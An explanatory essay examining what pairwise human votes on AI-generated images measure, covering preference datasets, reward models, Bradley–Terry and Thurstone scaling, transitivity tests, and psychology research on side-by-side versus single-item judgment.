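# What Pairwise Aesthetic Judgments Measure and What Tuning Image Generators on Them Optimizes

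## How image generators are tuned on people's choices between pictures

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Many current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. Developers first train such a model on a very large collection of captioned images. It learns to produce pictures like those in the collection, which are not quite what users want. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual complaints: missing or wrong objects, malformed limbs, styles that most people find unattractive, and harmful content.

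Preference tuning is a second round of training meant to close that gap. Developers show people two images made from the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and adjust the generator so that its output wins more of these choices. Each choice is a pairwise judgment, or vote, and a large collection of them is a preference dataset. Developers ask for comparisons because people seem to make them more easily and consistently than they give scores out of ten. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) makes this argument about image generation specifically.

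It is not clear what a vote between two pictures measures. A person may prefer one because it is good, easy to take in, familiar, or exciting for a few seconds, and the recorded vote is the same in each case.

### One vote, from prompt to tuned generator

In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected votes through a public web app. A user types a prompt, such as "A panda bear as a mad scientist", and the app returns two images. The user selects the preferred one or indicates a tie. The app replaces the rejected image with a new one and the user votes again, until the user changes the prompt. From the second vote onward, the user has usually already seen one of the two images. The team also piloted a version with four images and one with two images but no tie option. Two images with a tie option gave the best user engagement and the best agreement between raters.

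The dataset entry for this vote contains the prompt, the two images, an anonymous user number and a label. In the label, the winner gets all the weight, or each image gets half if the vote was a tie. The entry doesn't include a reason for the choice.

The next step is to train a reward model, a network that scores images and is meant to predict which ones people would choose. Kirstain and colleagues started from CLIP, an existing network that converts texts and images into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. During training, the network scores both images in a stored pair, and a formula (essentially the Bradley–Terry model) converts the difference between the scores into the probability that a person would choose one image over the other. The network is then adjusted to bring that probability closer to the recorded vote. Training took less than an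 hour on eight processors.

The resulting model, PickScore, predicted 70.5% of unseen votes correctly, compared with 68.0% for human judges and 56.8% for random guessing. Random guessing scores above 50% because the scoring gives partial credit for ties. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance superhuman, but they explain that the comparison is with friends and colleagues who did not know what the person typing the prompt had in mind.

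A reward model can already improve results without any change to the generator. When the team made 100 images per prompt and kept the one with the highest PickScore, judges preferred it to an ordinary output 71.4% of the time. Making 100 images to keep one is expensive, though, so developers usually want to change the generator itself. There are several ways to do this:

- Xu and colleagues let the reward model correct the generator directly. They found that good and bad images become distinguishable only after about 30 of 40 noise-removal steps. Their method therefore stops at a random late step, estimates the finished picture, scores it, and passes the correction back into the generator's weights.
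- Group-relative methods, known as GRPO, produce several images for one prompt and score them all. Training then makes the images that beat the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.
- Direct preference optimization, or DPO, needs no separate reward model. It trains on the stored pairs, pushing the generator toward winners and away from losers, measured against a frozen copy of the generator from before tuning (the reference model).

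### Who votes, and what they are told

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced HPDv3, the third version of the Human Preference Dataset, and compared it with earlier collections. The table shows HPDv3 beside the two datasets already mentioned.

| Dataset | Who votes | Comparisons | What voters are asked to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic (2023) | 6,394 users of a web app, judging images from their own prompts | 968,965 | Select the preferred image or indicate a tie |
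| ImageRewardDB (2023) | Trained annotators, judging images from other people's prompts | 136,892 | Rank four to nine images, weighing match to the prompt, freedom from errors, and harmlessness |
| HPDv3 (2025) | Screened annotators, plus choices by users of the generator Midjourney | 1.17 million | Weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities together, then choose the preferred image |

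These three questions differ, and Pick-a-Pic's comes closest to asking only which picture the voter prefers. Its voters wrote the prompts themselves, so they are likely to vote against a picture that doesn't match what they intended, even without being told to check for this.

The ImageRewardDB annotators worked under much tighter rules. Before ranking the images, they rated each one on seven-point scales for match to the prompt, fidelity and overall quality. Fidelity here means that things have the correct shape, such as Spider-Man having two legs or a unicorn having one horn. For most tasks, annotators were told to put fidelity and harmlessness above match to the prompt, unless one image matched far better and was only slightly worse otherwise. Their rankings therefore reflect these rules as well as their own preferences. The company hired only people whose test answers agreed well enough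 with those of the researchers and the other annotators.

HPDv3 is somewhere in between. The instruction, given in the supplement to *HPSv3*, names several qualities to consider, warns voters not to judge only by how well the picture fits the text, and ends with "choose the one you prefer." Ma and colleagues say they imposed no fixed standard because preference is subjective, but they required each annotator to match at least 16 of 20 answers from a set labeled by professional artists. Someone with consistent but unusual taste could fail that test.

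The first version of this dataset has about 25,000 choices from the chat server of Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion generators. The second, also earlier than the current one, has 798,000 choices over 434,000 images. *Finding the subjective truth* describes a commercial collection of two million votes by the annotation company Rapidata. Annotators answered "Which image do you prefer?" and separate questions about plausibility and match to the caption.

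Developers often combine these sources. The reward model in *HPSv3* was trained on about 1.5 million pairs: 652,000 from the new collection, 250,000 from the second version, 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageRewardDB and 150,000 from Midjourney users. The model therefore learns a single score from answers to different questions.

The votes also stay in use for a long time. *FestDPO* (2026), a method for tuning fast generators, uses the second release of Pick-a-Pic, which has 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts. The images in that release come from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and other generators of that period. Newer open collections include images from more recent models. The eye-tracking study *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) used two of them, with images from generators including FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and DALL-E 3.

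### Leaderboards and current generators

Public leaderboards count the same kind of vote. Visitors to the site Arena compare outputs without knowing which model made which, and the site converts wins and losses into a score. Arena (2026) had 4,269,684 votes on 42 image generators by January 19, 2026. An OpenAI model led with 1238 points, followed by a Google model with 1231, a gap within the margins of error. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of the Arena boards, states that the ranking reflects users' subjective preference and is not an absolute test of ability.

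The evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs a similar leaderboard. According to 快科技's *仅次于OpenAI！智象未来图像生成模型评分位列全球第二* (2026), the generator HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 reached second place there based on a little over 4,000 comparisons.

Companies treat these ranks as headline results. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) announces a new generator by its position and its gain of 79 points over the previous version. On the usual Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, a 79-point lead means the new model would win about 61 of every 100 votes against the older one and lose about 39.

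A model's high rank does not show that its developer tuned it on votes, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a closed model was tuned this way. Open models are better documented. *Visual Generation in the New Era* connects group-relative tuning with Alibaba's Qwen-Image and Wan-Image and with JoyAI-Image from the Chinese retailer JD. Researchers also tune older open models to test reward models. *HPSv3*, for example, describes 300 rounds of such training on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four reward models, and reports that all four made the images more attractive.

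### Four assumptions

The procedure works only if several things hold that the vote itself cannot establish.

Tuning on people's choices between pictures assumes that a longer or later look would not change the result much. The *HPSv3* supplement reports timings for two sample items. Voters took 9.6 seconds on average for one and 5.7 seconds for the other, and the fastest took about one second. Kirstain and colleagues evidently thought that a vote can be too quick, because they banned users who judged at an unreasonable speed.

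**A standard reward model gives an image one score for everybody.** Pick-a-Pic's user numbers make it possible to group votes by person, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward to each of the 631 users with the most votes. Most large collections instead remove disagreement. For HPDv3, between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, and the reward model was trained only on pairs with a confidence level of at least 95%. *DyCoRM* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset, keeps a label only if more than 70% of annotators agree on it. Such filtering removes careless votes, but it also removes pictures that some people love and others dislike, so a reward model has little data to learn from about them.

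Scoring a picture by itself with a single number assumes that a preference depends on the quality of each image alone, not on any interaction between the two. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. Some recent work tries to split the score into parts. In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had annotators answer up to 61 yes-or-no questions about features of an image such as lighting, detail and composition. Their model still multiplies each answer by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a single number, although they also use the separate parts when choosing pairs for tuning.

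**Tuning assumes that the preference will hold later.** The published procedures for Pick-a-Pic, ImageRewardDB and HPDv3 don't describe asking voters to judge the same pair again after a week or a month. This may be the least examined of the four assumptions. Tuning relies on it heavily, because a choice between two pictures in 2023 can still influence what a generator produces in 2026 for users who didn't vote.

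### Lasting value, passing effects and shared taste

Whether the last assumption is reasonable depends on how much the votes reflect lasting value and how much they reflect transient effects. *Lasting value* is whatever makes an image still worth looking at after repeated, attentive viewing. A *transient effect* is an influence on liking that fades or reverses with time, repetition or closer attention. Transient effects may include processing fluency (how easily a viewer takes in an image), familiarity, and arousal (how much the image excites the viewer).

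Neither definition depends on how quickly a viewer judges. A viewer may notice a sixth finger in half a second and still be bothered by it a year later, so a quick judgment can reflect a lasting reaction. Viewers may also come to value some pictures only after seeing them several times, and their first votes would not reflect that.

One of three broad answers to what votes measure is that they track lasting quality. Much of what voters reject is plainly defective. ImageRewardDB annotators found problems with bodies in about 21% of images, averaged over prompt categories, and a malformed hand looks no better after repeated viewing. If faults like these decide most votes, tuning on the votes should produce pictures that people continue to prefer.

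Votes could also reflect appeal that doesn't last. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that people usually prefer images made with a higher guidance scale, a setting that makes the generator follow the prompt more strongly, and they suspect this is because such images are more vivid. That vividness may have lasting appeal, or it may help an image win a side-by-side comparison but become tiresome to someone who sees it every day.

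Votes may instead track the average taste of one group at one moment. About 89% of the HPDv3 annotators were between 18 and 40 years old, and the supplement describes their familiarity with current fashion trends as an advantage. Each annotator's preferences could be stable and still poorly predict what other people like, or what anyone will like in twenty years.

Each of these answers can be right about a different share of the votes. They predict different results if someone repeats the comparison. If the same people view the pictures many times, preferences based on lasting quality should persist, while those based on passing effects should weaken. If the votes record one group's taste, the result should change when other people vote.

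## Turning choices into a score

A preference dataset contains only wins, losses and ties, but tuning a generator usually requires a number for each image. Psychologists worked out how to turn comparisons into scores almost a century ago, when they wanted to grade things like handwriting and children's drawings. Image reward models still use essentially the same method.

### Noisy reactions

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions does not always choose the same one. He proposed that a viewer's reaction to a sample varies from one look to the next, falling somewhat above or below the most common reaction. In his account, the viewer chooses whichever sample gets the stronger reaction at that moment.

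This noise makes measurement possible. If reactions never varied, the better sample would win every vote, whether it was slightly better or far better. Because they do vary, two samples of similar quality split the votes and two very different ones do not, so the split indicates how far apart they are. Thurstone's law puts this as

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the values of the two items, and σ₁ and σ₂ are how much reactions to each one vary. x₁₂ converts the first item's share of the votes to a distance on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The term r is the correlation between the two reactions within one comparison. A viewer in a generous mood may overrate both items, which makes r positive. An unusually fine item may make its neighbor look worse, which makes r negative. Thurstone thought this contrast effect was slight for complicated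 things such as drawings, and set r to zero for them.

The simplest version of the law also assumes that reactions to every item vary equally. Thurstone warned against assuming this without a test. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example in which specimen B beats A in 71% of judgments and C beats B in 71%. The gap in quality between B and C is still one and a half times the gap between A and B, because reactions to the better specimens vary more. Similarly, a strange picture that viewers love one day and dislike the next might need a bigger advantage than a plain one to win the same share of votes.

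Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct" and said that anyone building one must first specify what people are judging, such as weight, grayness or excellence. The law applies most directly to one person who judges each pair many times. Thurstone was willing to extend it to a group whose members each judge a pair once, as long as the group isn't "split in some curious way" over some feature of the items. A preference dataset contains judgments from a group, so its noise includes disagreement between people as well as inconsistency in each person's own judgments.

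### From vote counts to scores

Most current work uses a close relative of Thurstone's law, the Bradley–Terry model. Each item a has a positive score u(a), and

P(a beats b) = u(a) / (u(a) + u(b))

An item with a score of 3 should therefore win three out of four votes against an item with a score of 1. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Newman, 2022, *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*). Simple win rates can't replace these scores because an item's win rate depends on which items it was compared with (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026, *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*).

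The three abstract paintings in this example come from a 20-painting experiment by Kattner and Gast (2022), reported in *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*. The numbered labels identify paintings by John Wells, André Masson and Jean Dubuffet. Each pair was judged by 144 people.

| Pair | Votes | Votes the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Wells 1 against Masson 1 | 82–62 | 84–60 |
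| Masson 1 against Dubuffet 3 | 130–14 | 132–12 |
| Wells 1 against Dubuffet 3 | 137–7 | 135–9 |

Wells 1 has 219 wins in all, Masson 1 has 192 and Dubuffet 3 has 21. Zermelo's procedure first gives every painting a score of 1. It then replaces each score with the painting's total wins divided by a sum over its opponents. Each opponent adds to that sum the number of votes between the two paintings divided by their combined scores. A strong opponent adds less, so a win against it counts for more.

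After one pass, the three scores are in the ratio 10.4 : 9.1 : 1, the same as the ratio of wins. The second pass gives 14.0 : 11.4 : 1, and further passes converge to about 15.2 : 10.9 : 1. The vote counts predicted from these final scores are all within two votes of the observed counts. Newman's version of the procedure reaches the same answer, in some cases over a hundred times faster.

Reward models use the logarithm of the score, s = ln u, which turns the formula into

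P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(a) − s(b)))

The three paintings now score 2.72, 2.39 and 0, and only the differences matter. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives this logistic form as the standard assumption for learning from preferences. A reward model computes each score from the image and the prompt instead of storing a table of scores, so it can also score images that nobody has voted on.

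The scores have no natural unit or zero point. Multiplying all three values of u by ten would leave every prediction the same. Newman fixes the scale by setting the average strength to 1, so a score is the odds of beating an average item (about 2.8 to 1 for Wells 1 in this group). If everyone came to like all the paintings twice as much, or half as much, the votes would not show it.

Newman notes that the fitting procedure has a definite answer only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. Pick-a-Pic voters compared images made from the same prompt, so no such chain connects a panda from one prompt to a castle from another. A reward model trained on these votes will still score both images, but the difference between their scores comes from how the network generalizes, and no vote tests it directly.

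### What a single score requires

Giving each item one score restricts the patterns that votes can follow. Suppose that a beats b at least half the time, and b beats c at least half the time. There are three levels of consistency that the votes between a and c might meet:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: a beats c at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: a beats c at least as often as the smaller of the other two winning shares.
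- Strong stochastic transitivity: a beats c at least as often as the larger of the two.

In the example, Wells 1 got 57% of the votes against Masson 1, which got 90% against Dubuffet 3. The strong condition requires Wells 1 to get at least 90% against Dubuffet 3, and it got 95%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) states that the strong condition follows from any model that gives each item one value plus independent noise of the same kind. Such models include the Bradley–Terry model and the equal-noise version of Thurstone's.

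If even the weak condition fails, there is no ranking for a score to represent. The psychologist Amos Tversky pointed out in 1969 that such failures cannot come from inconsistency alone. They can arise when people judge different pairs by different standards, such as color for a and b, composition for b and c, and subject for c and a.

The Bradley–Terry model also requires the ratio between two items' scores, such as 15.2 to 10.9 for Wells 1 and Masson 1, to stay the same whatever else people are judging. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) report that experiments have found systematic violations, and that the economist Gérard Debreu anticipated the best-known one in 1960. In Debreu's example, a listener is equally likely to choose a recording of a Debussy quartet or of a Beethoven symphony, and a shop then adds the same symphony under another conductor. If all three recordings have equal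 scores, the model predicts that the chance of choosing Debussy falls from a half to a third. A listener who mainly cares about the composer would still choose Debussy about half the time.

Near-duplicates also cause problems in pairwise votes, and images made from one prompt are often near-duplicates. Suppose a picture of a castle and a portrait split the vote evenly, and a second version of the castle, with a slightly better sky, beats the first 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that the new castle will also beat the portrait 95% of the time. But a slightly better sky is unlikely to win over many people who prefer portraits. Wickelmaier and Schmid, who wrote software for fitting these models, call similarity between items a major reason to abandon the Bradley–Terry model.

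Tversky's alternative, elimination by aspects, gives scores to features of the items. Features that both items share cancel out:

P(a beats b) = (total score of features only a has) / (total score of features only a has + total score of features only b has)

Suppose the castle and the portrait are each worth 10 and the better sky is worth 0.5. The new castle always beats the old one, because the sky is the only difference between them. It wins 10.5 of every 20.5 votes against the portrait, or 51%. These votes break the strong condition but meet the moderate one, and elimination by aspects requires only the moderate one. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) describe the mental process behind it as eliminating options one feature at a time, without weighing features against each other. The practical drawback is that someone has to decide which features to include.

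### Twenty paintings and twenty faces

Kattner and Gast tested whether votes on pictures meet these requirements. They recruited 145 people online to rate 20 abstract paintings from −10 to +10. The participants then chose the painting they liked better in each of the 190 possible pairs and rated the 20 paintings again. The paintings came from four artists, and only one participant correctly recognized any of them. The session took about 12 minutes on average, or roughly three seconds per judgment.

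Individual participants were quite consistent. Kattner and Gast counted circular triads, in which someone prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. Twenty paintings form 1,140 groups of three, and random clicking makes a quarter of them, or 285, circular. The average participant produced 39. Kattner and Gast dropped the data of one person who produced 279, leaving 144 people.

They then pooled the votes and checked the same 1,140 groups for transitivity. The weak condition failed in two groups, the moderate condition in 12 and the strong condition in 206, or 18%. Many small violations are expected even if the Bradley–Terry model is right, because with 144 votes per pair, chance alone typically moves an even split by about four percentage points. A test of overall fit compares all 190 observed splits with those predicted from the scores. If the model is correct, the test statistic should be near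 171, and for the paintings it was 164.4 (p = 0.63).

So the data did not contradict the model, but this does not show that the model is true. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, makes this point about tests that assume transitivity and look for violations. A study with too few votes would easily pass such a test. Toyoda's own test assumes that weak transitivity fails and supports transitivity only if the data reject that assumption. Kattner and Gast used the older kind of test, but two failures in 1,140 groups is still reassuring.

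The fitted scores covered a 16.6-fold range, from Dubuffet 3 at the bottom to Wells 1 at the top. The three-painting example gave 15.2, so the other 17 paintings changed the ratio only slightly, as independence requires. The ratio means that the model predicts odds of 16.6 to 1 that Wells 1 would be chosen over Dubuffet 3. Kattner and Gast read it as meaning that people liked Wells 1 more than 16 times as much, but the odds depend on noise in the choices as well as on liking. Adding voters who click at random would shrink the range without changing how much anyone likes the paintings.

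Ratings followed the logarithm of the scores. Average ratings before the votes ran from −3.13 to 3.40, a range of about 6.5 points, while the scores spanned roughly four doublings. Each doubling of the score therefore went with an increase of about 1.6 rating points. The logarithm accounted for 89% of the variation in ratings before the votes and 97% afterward. The closer match afterward may mean that comparing the paintings helped people settle their opinions, or that they tried to stay consistent with their votes.

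The average rating also rose, from −0.32 before the votes to 0.56 after them, possibly because of the mere exposure effect (a change in liking caused only by having seen something before). The size of the change differed between artists. Each painting appeared in 19 pairs, in random order, between the two ratings, so its score combines votes from its first appearance through its nineteenth.

**The Bradley–Terry model fit faces less well.** In a second experiment, 197 people judged photographs of ten young women and ten young men. Kattner and Gast again excluded one person who had clicked at random. The model failed the test of fit, with a statistic of 225.3 where about 171 was expected (p = 0.003). Adding the gender of the face as an aspect lowered the statistic to 196.9 (p = 0.08), an acceptable but marginal fit. In that version, liking varied 25.6-fold across the faces.

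The plain model also worked when Kattner and Gast fitted women's and men's votes separately. The original failure may therefore have come partly from pooling voters with different tastes, although a poor fit is also harder to detect in smaller groups. Whatever the cause, the one-score model failed even on 20 similar portraits with neutral expressions, and reward models apply it to pictures of almost anything.

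### Near ties

Even when one score per image is a reasonable model, it can take a lot of votes to show which of two scores is higher. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb for the number of votes needed to have a 90% chance of detecting a real preference, using the usual 5% significance level:

votes needed ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the distance from an even split. Reliably detecting a true 60–40 preference takes about 263 votes, and a 55–45 preference takes about 1,050. If the 82–62 result for Wells 1 over Masson 1 reflects the true split, detecting it reliably would take about 550 votes, nearly four times as many as Kattner and Gast had for that pair.

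Lee applied this to Pick-a-Pic, grouping the votes by prompt and by the two generators that made the images. Of the 5,016 groups with at least ten votes, 710 (14.2%) had splits between 40–60 and 60–40. The median split among these near ties was about 54.5 to 45.5, and Lee estimates that a typical near tie would need around 1,600 votes.

The 14.2% is only a rough estimate of how many image pairs are near ties. A group can contain several different images from the same two generators, so it isn't equivalent to a single image pair. With only ten votes, a perfectly even contest would fall outside the 40–60 range about a third of the time, and a lopsided one could fall inside it. Lee also left out votes where people reported no difference, which probably makes near ties look rarer than they are.

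A reward model learns from many similar pairs at once, so nobody has to decide which image in each pair is better. But near ties limit how well the model can predict votes. If voters split 60–40 on a pair, no model can predict more than 60% of those votes correctly, so part of PickScore's 29.5% error rate may be impossible to remove. Developers who train only on pairs with high agreement, as the HPDv3 team did, avoid this problem by leaving out the harder cases.

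Leaderboards have to compare closely matched generators, since their purpose is to separate the best ones. The seven-point gap between the top two image generators on Arena in January 2026 corresponds to an expected vote split of about 51–49. By Lee's formula, confirming a difference that small would take around 26,000 votes directly comparing the two.

### Reliability and validity

All of these checks concern reliability, which is how well a measurement agrees with itself or with a repeat measurement. Validity is whether the measurement captures what its user wants to know. Looking back on the law in *The Measurement of Value*, published posthumously in 1959, Thurstone called the unit of the scale "frankly subjective" but said that the law still provides checks of internal consistency. Those checks can't establish what the scale measures. If Kattner and Gast's participants had simply chosen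 the bluer painting each time, with occasional mistakes, their votes would have been transitive and could have fitted the model very well, but the scores would have measured blueness.

The close match with the ratings is some evidence of validity, because two ways of asking about liking gave similar answers. But the same people gave both answers within a few minutes. The first and second ratings also agreed closely (a correlation of 0.92 across the 20 paintings), again within a single session. Neither result shows whether people would like the same paintings a month later.

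Methods for removing bad voters have a similar limit. Aczel and colleagues assume that each voter follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability q, the voter's quality, and otherwise flips a coin. The estimate of q rises when a voter's choices match what the model already predicts. People who click at random therefore have less influence, but a careful voter with unusual taste would also get a low q.

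The formula does not include when people voted or why. Suppose, for simplicity, that an image's logarithmic score is the sum of a lasting part and a passing part. An image that wins 73% of its votes against another has an advantage of 1.0. That advantage could be entirely lasting, or it could combine a passing advantage of 1.5 with a lasting disadvantage of 0.5, in which case the image would win only 38% of the votes once the passing part had faded. Collecting a million more votes on the same day would measure the total advantage more precisely but would not distinguish the two cases.

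## How the conditions of voting differ from the conditions of looking

A voter sees two pictures side by side, usually decides within seconds, and usually knows that a machine made both. Someone who later sees the winning picture on a book cover or a wall sees it alone, perhaps every day, and may not know where it came from. A vote may therefore depend partly on conditions that the later viewer never encounters.

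### Side by side and alone

Psychologists call judging options together joint evaluation, and judging one option alone separate evaluation. In *The evaluability hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) studied cases where people prefer one option when they see both and the other when they judge each alone. Hsee argues that this happens because some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison and others are easy. A person looking at a single portrait can easily tell that the face has three eyes, but not whether the colors are slightly richer than they might have been. The richer colors become obvious beside a duller version and can then affect the choice.

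Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, applied this idea to predictions and choices. They propose that people sort options coarsely in separate evaluation, as good if above some reference point and bad if below it, but respond to every difference in quality in joint evaluation. Comparison should therefore exaggerate differences of degree, such as between good and slightly better, but not differences between good and bad.

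In one experiment, 249 students imagined they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. One group compared four sales figures and predicted how happy each would make them on a scale of 1 to 9. Each of the other students saw only one figure.

| Copies sold | Average happiness when comparing all four figures | Average happiness when seeing one figure alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
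| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Among students who compared the sales figures, going from no copies to 80 added 1.7 points, and going from 80 to 240 added 5.2. Among those who saw only one figure, the same increases added 5.0 and 0.7 points. Comparison made 80 sales look like a poor result, although students who saw only that figure were pleased with it. A good picture might similarly look dull beside a more spectacular one.

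The effect disappeared when Hsee and Zhang replaced sales with grades from A to D. Students already know how good a B is, so they learn little from comparing it with other grades. People with a lot of experience with pictures may be less affected for the same reason.

Because imagining book sales is far from real experience, another experiment used chocolate. Students in China chose between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Some chose for themselves, while others were told to choose whatever would make fellow students happiest. Those fellow students would never hear of the alternative. In both groups of choosers, 65% picked writing about a failure with the larger chocolate.

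Students who received one option without choosing saw it differently, rating the success with the small chocolate at 2.41 and the failure with the large one at −0.71 on a scale from −4 to +4. The larger chocolate was no more enjoyable to eat. The people choosing for others were in much the same position as voters in a preference dataset, whose comparisons help decide what other people will see one picture at a time.

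The evidence for this bias is mixed. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the original experiments with 824 online participants. They reproduced the poem-book result. In the other experiment, on how people feel after working through 10 or 25 positive or negative words, participants making comparisons did not consistently exaggerate the difference. They did not repeat the chocolate experiment, and *Distinction Bias*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt.

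None of these experiments used pictures. If the effect carries over to them, side-by-side votes give too much weight to differences of degree, such as slightly stronger contrast or finer detail, but probably not to a malformed hand, which a viewer would notice in a single picture. This fits Kirstain and colleagues' suspicion that vividness helps images win votes, though people may simply like vivid images in any setting.

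Separate evaluation isn't always the better guide to value. Someone who lives with a picture for years may gradually notice qualities that a comparison would have shown immediately. Hsee and Zhang treat separate and joint evaluation as ends of a continuum. A homeowner mostly experiences one house alone but may occasionally compare it with other people's houses or with one they could have bought. A person scrolling through a feed of images is somewhere in the middle.

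### Ease of processing in a mixed series

People tend to like things more when they can take them in easily, and comparison seems to matter here too. In *Everything's Relative?*, Forster, Gerger and Leder (2015) showed people line drawings of everyday objects for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds each, some clear and others overlaid with visual noise.

In the first experiment, 32 people saw only clear drawings and another 32 saw only noisy ones. People rated the clear drawings about 0.9 points easier to perceive on a seven-point scale but did not like them more, with average liking of 3.8 for clear drawings and 3.9 for noisy ones. In the second experiment, 33 people saw both kinds mixed together, and liking averaged 4.3 for clear drawings and 3.2 for noisy ones.

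Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, review similar results and argue that a change in ease affects judgments more than the level of ease does. They reason that changes are easier to notice and often mean that something in the surroundings is different and needs to be reassessed.

In one experiment Wänke and Hansen describe, people rated statements in high-contrast print as more likely to be true than statements in faint print, but only when the contrast differed from that of the statements just before. In another, descriptions of moral violations, such as a family eating its dead dog, seemed less objectionable in clear print, but only after a run of faint print. They also report that repeated exposure increased liking only when people saw the familiar items mixed with new ones.

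Wänke and Hansen think context mainly changes how people use the feeling of ease, and has less effect on the feeling itself. The first drawing experiment supports this, because people noticed that clear drawings were easier to see but still didn't like them more. Wänke and Hansen accept that the absolute level of ease may also matter. Most experiments can't separate the effect of that level from the effect of a change in ease, because making something easier or harder to process also creates a change from what came before.

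A vote between two images lets the voter directly compare how easy each is to take in. A simple composition could therefore have an advantage over a complex one that disappears when it is viewed alone. The size of this effect in real votes is uncertain, because Forster and colleagues showed their drawings one at a time, for less than half a second each. They also warn that for richer material, such as faces or consumer products, personal taste may outweigh small differences in ease.

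### Why pairs still give cleaner data

The main alternative to voting on pairs is to rate each image by itself, and there is good evidence that pairs produce more agreement. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts use both methods. Fifteen specialists in traditional Chinese painting judged 150 works in three categories, with five specialists per category. Each specialist scored every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, color, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared the paintings in pairs on the same five qualities.

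The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from pairwise choices than from ratings. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for pairs and 0.697 for ratings. Zhao and colleagues also used each expert's ratings to infer a choice for each pair of paintings. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they chose directly, but on only 28.7% when their choices were inferred from ratings. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.373 for direct choices and 0.306 for inferred ones, so the experts still disagreed considerably even when they chose directly.

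A likely reason is that people use rating scales differently. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Choosing between two paintings doesn't require people to agree on what a 4 means.

Each expert made many more pairwise judgments than ratings, which could have made the pairwise rankings steadier. Zhao and colleagues checked this by equalizing the number of judgments, and the pairwise rankings were still steadier. The effect of order is harder to rule out, because the experts always rated the paintings first and so knew them better by the time they compared them. They also worked under better conditions than most voters, with a minimum of 10 seconds per pair and a written guide to each quality.

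Higher agreement shows that the experts were responding to something in common, with less noise, but not that a later viewer will care about the same thing. In the chocolate experiment, people who saw both sizes predicted on average that the larger one would be more enjoyable. They could have agreed on this unanimously and still been wrong. Joint evaluation may create some of the agreement, because it makes small differences in sharpness or color visible to everyone.

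Zhao and colleagues also compared the rankings with a standard separate from the votes, the high, medium and low quality levels that the experts had assigned after discussing the paintings. For sets of three paintings, one from each level, rankings from pairs matched the experts' order 92% of the time, against 86% for rankings from ratings. This suggests that pairs capture more of what experts conclude after discussion, although the standard is still expert opinion from the same project.

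Unlike pairwise votes, ratings give some indication of whether a picture is good at all, since a vote between two bad paintings still produces a winner. Zhao and colleagues therefore used pairwise votes to set the order and paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on to fix the scale. But the ratings were not separate evaluations in Hsee's sense, because each expert rated 50 paintings in a series and could look at reference examples throughout. A stricter test would show each person a single picture.

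### New Coke

People preferred New Coke in comparative taste tests, but many customers then refused to accept it. Coca-Cola announced the new formula, its first change in 99 years, on April 23, 1985, after taste tests with nearly 200,000 people. By June its hotline was receiving 1,500 calls a day, up from 400 before the change. The original drink returned on July 11, after 79 days. These figures come from *New Coke*, the company's own history of the episode.

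*Big Launches are Hard to Predict* (Kohavi, 2024) reports some of the test results from a book by Thomas Oliver. Pepsi had beaten the old Coke by 10 to 15 points in blind tests, and the new formula beat Pepsi by six to eight. Tasters also preferred the new formula to the old one, according to the American Marketing Association. That comparison mattered most for replacing the old drink, but the company's history gives no percentage for it.

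A popular explanation for New Coke's failure is that a sweeter drink wins on the first sip but becomes unpleasant over a whole can. If that were right, New Coke would closely parallel a vivid picture that wins a quick vote and then becomes tiresome. Coca-Cola itself had used the message "One sip is not enough" to make the same argument against Pepsi's taste tests.

However, the company also ran a longer test. According to Kohavi, it sent 200 households of heavy soft-drink users two cases each of a trial drink in ordinary Coke bottles. It told them the drink was "processed differently," and they approved overwhelmingly. This is evidence against the first-sip explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the trial appears to have taken place before the final formula was ready.

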